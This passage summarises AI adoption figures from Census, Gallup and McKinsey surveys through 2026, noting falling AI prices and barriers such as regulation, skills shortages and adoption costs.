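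By December 2026 the Census figure had reached a quarter of businesses, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, Fortune reported. Gallup polls found that 50% of American workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, and 13% used it daily. In the third quarter of 2026 the figures were 53% and 16%. Over roughly the same period the price of a given level of AI ability probably fell several-fold, so the price of the AI itself was probably not the main obstacle to adoption. Baily and colleagues point to regulation, a shortage of skills and high adoption costs. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, only 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, the same share as before.
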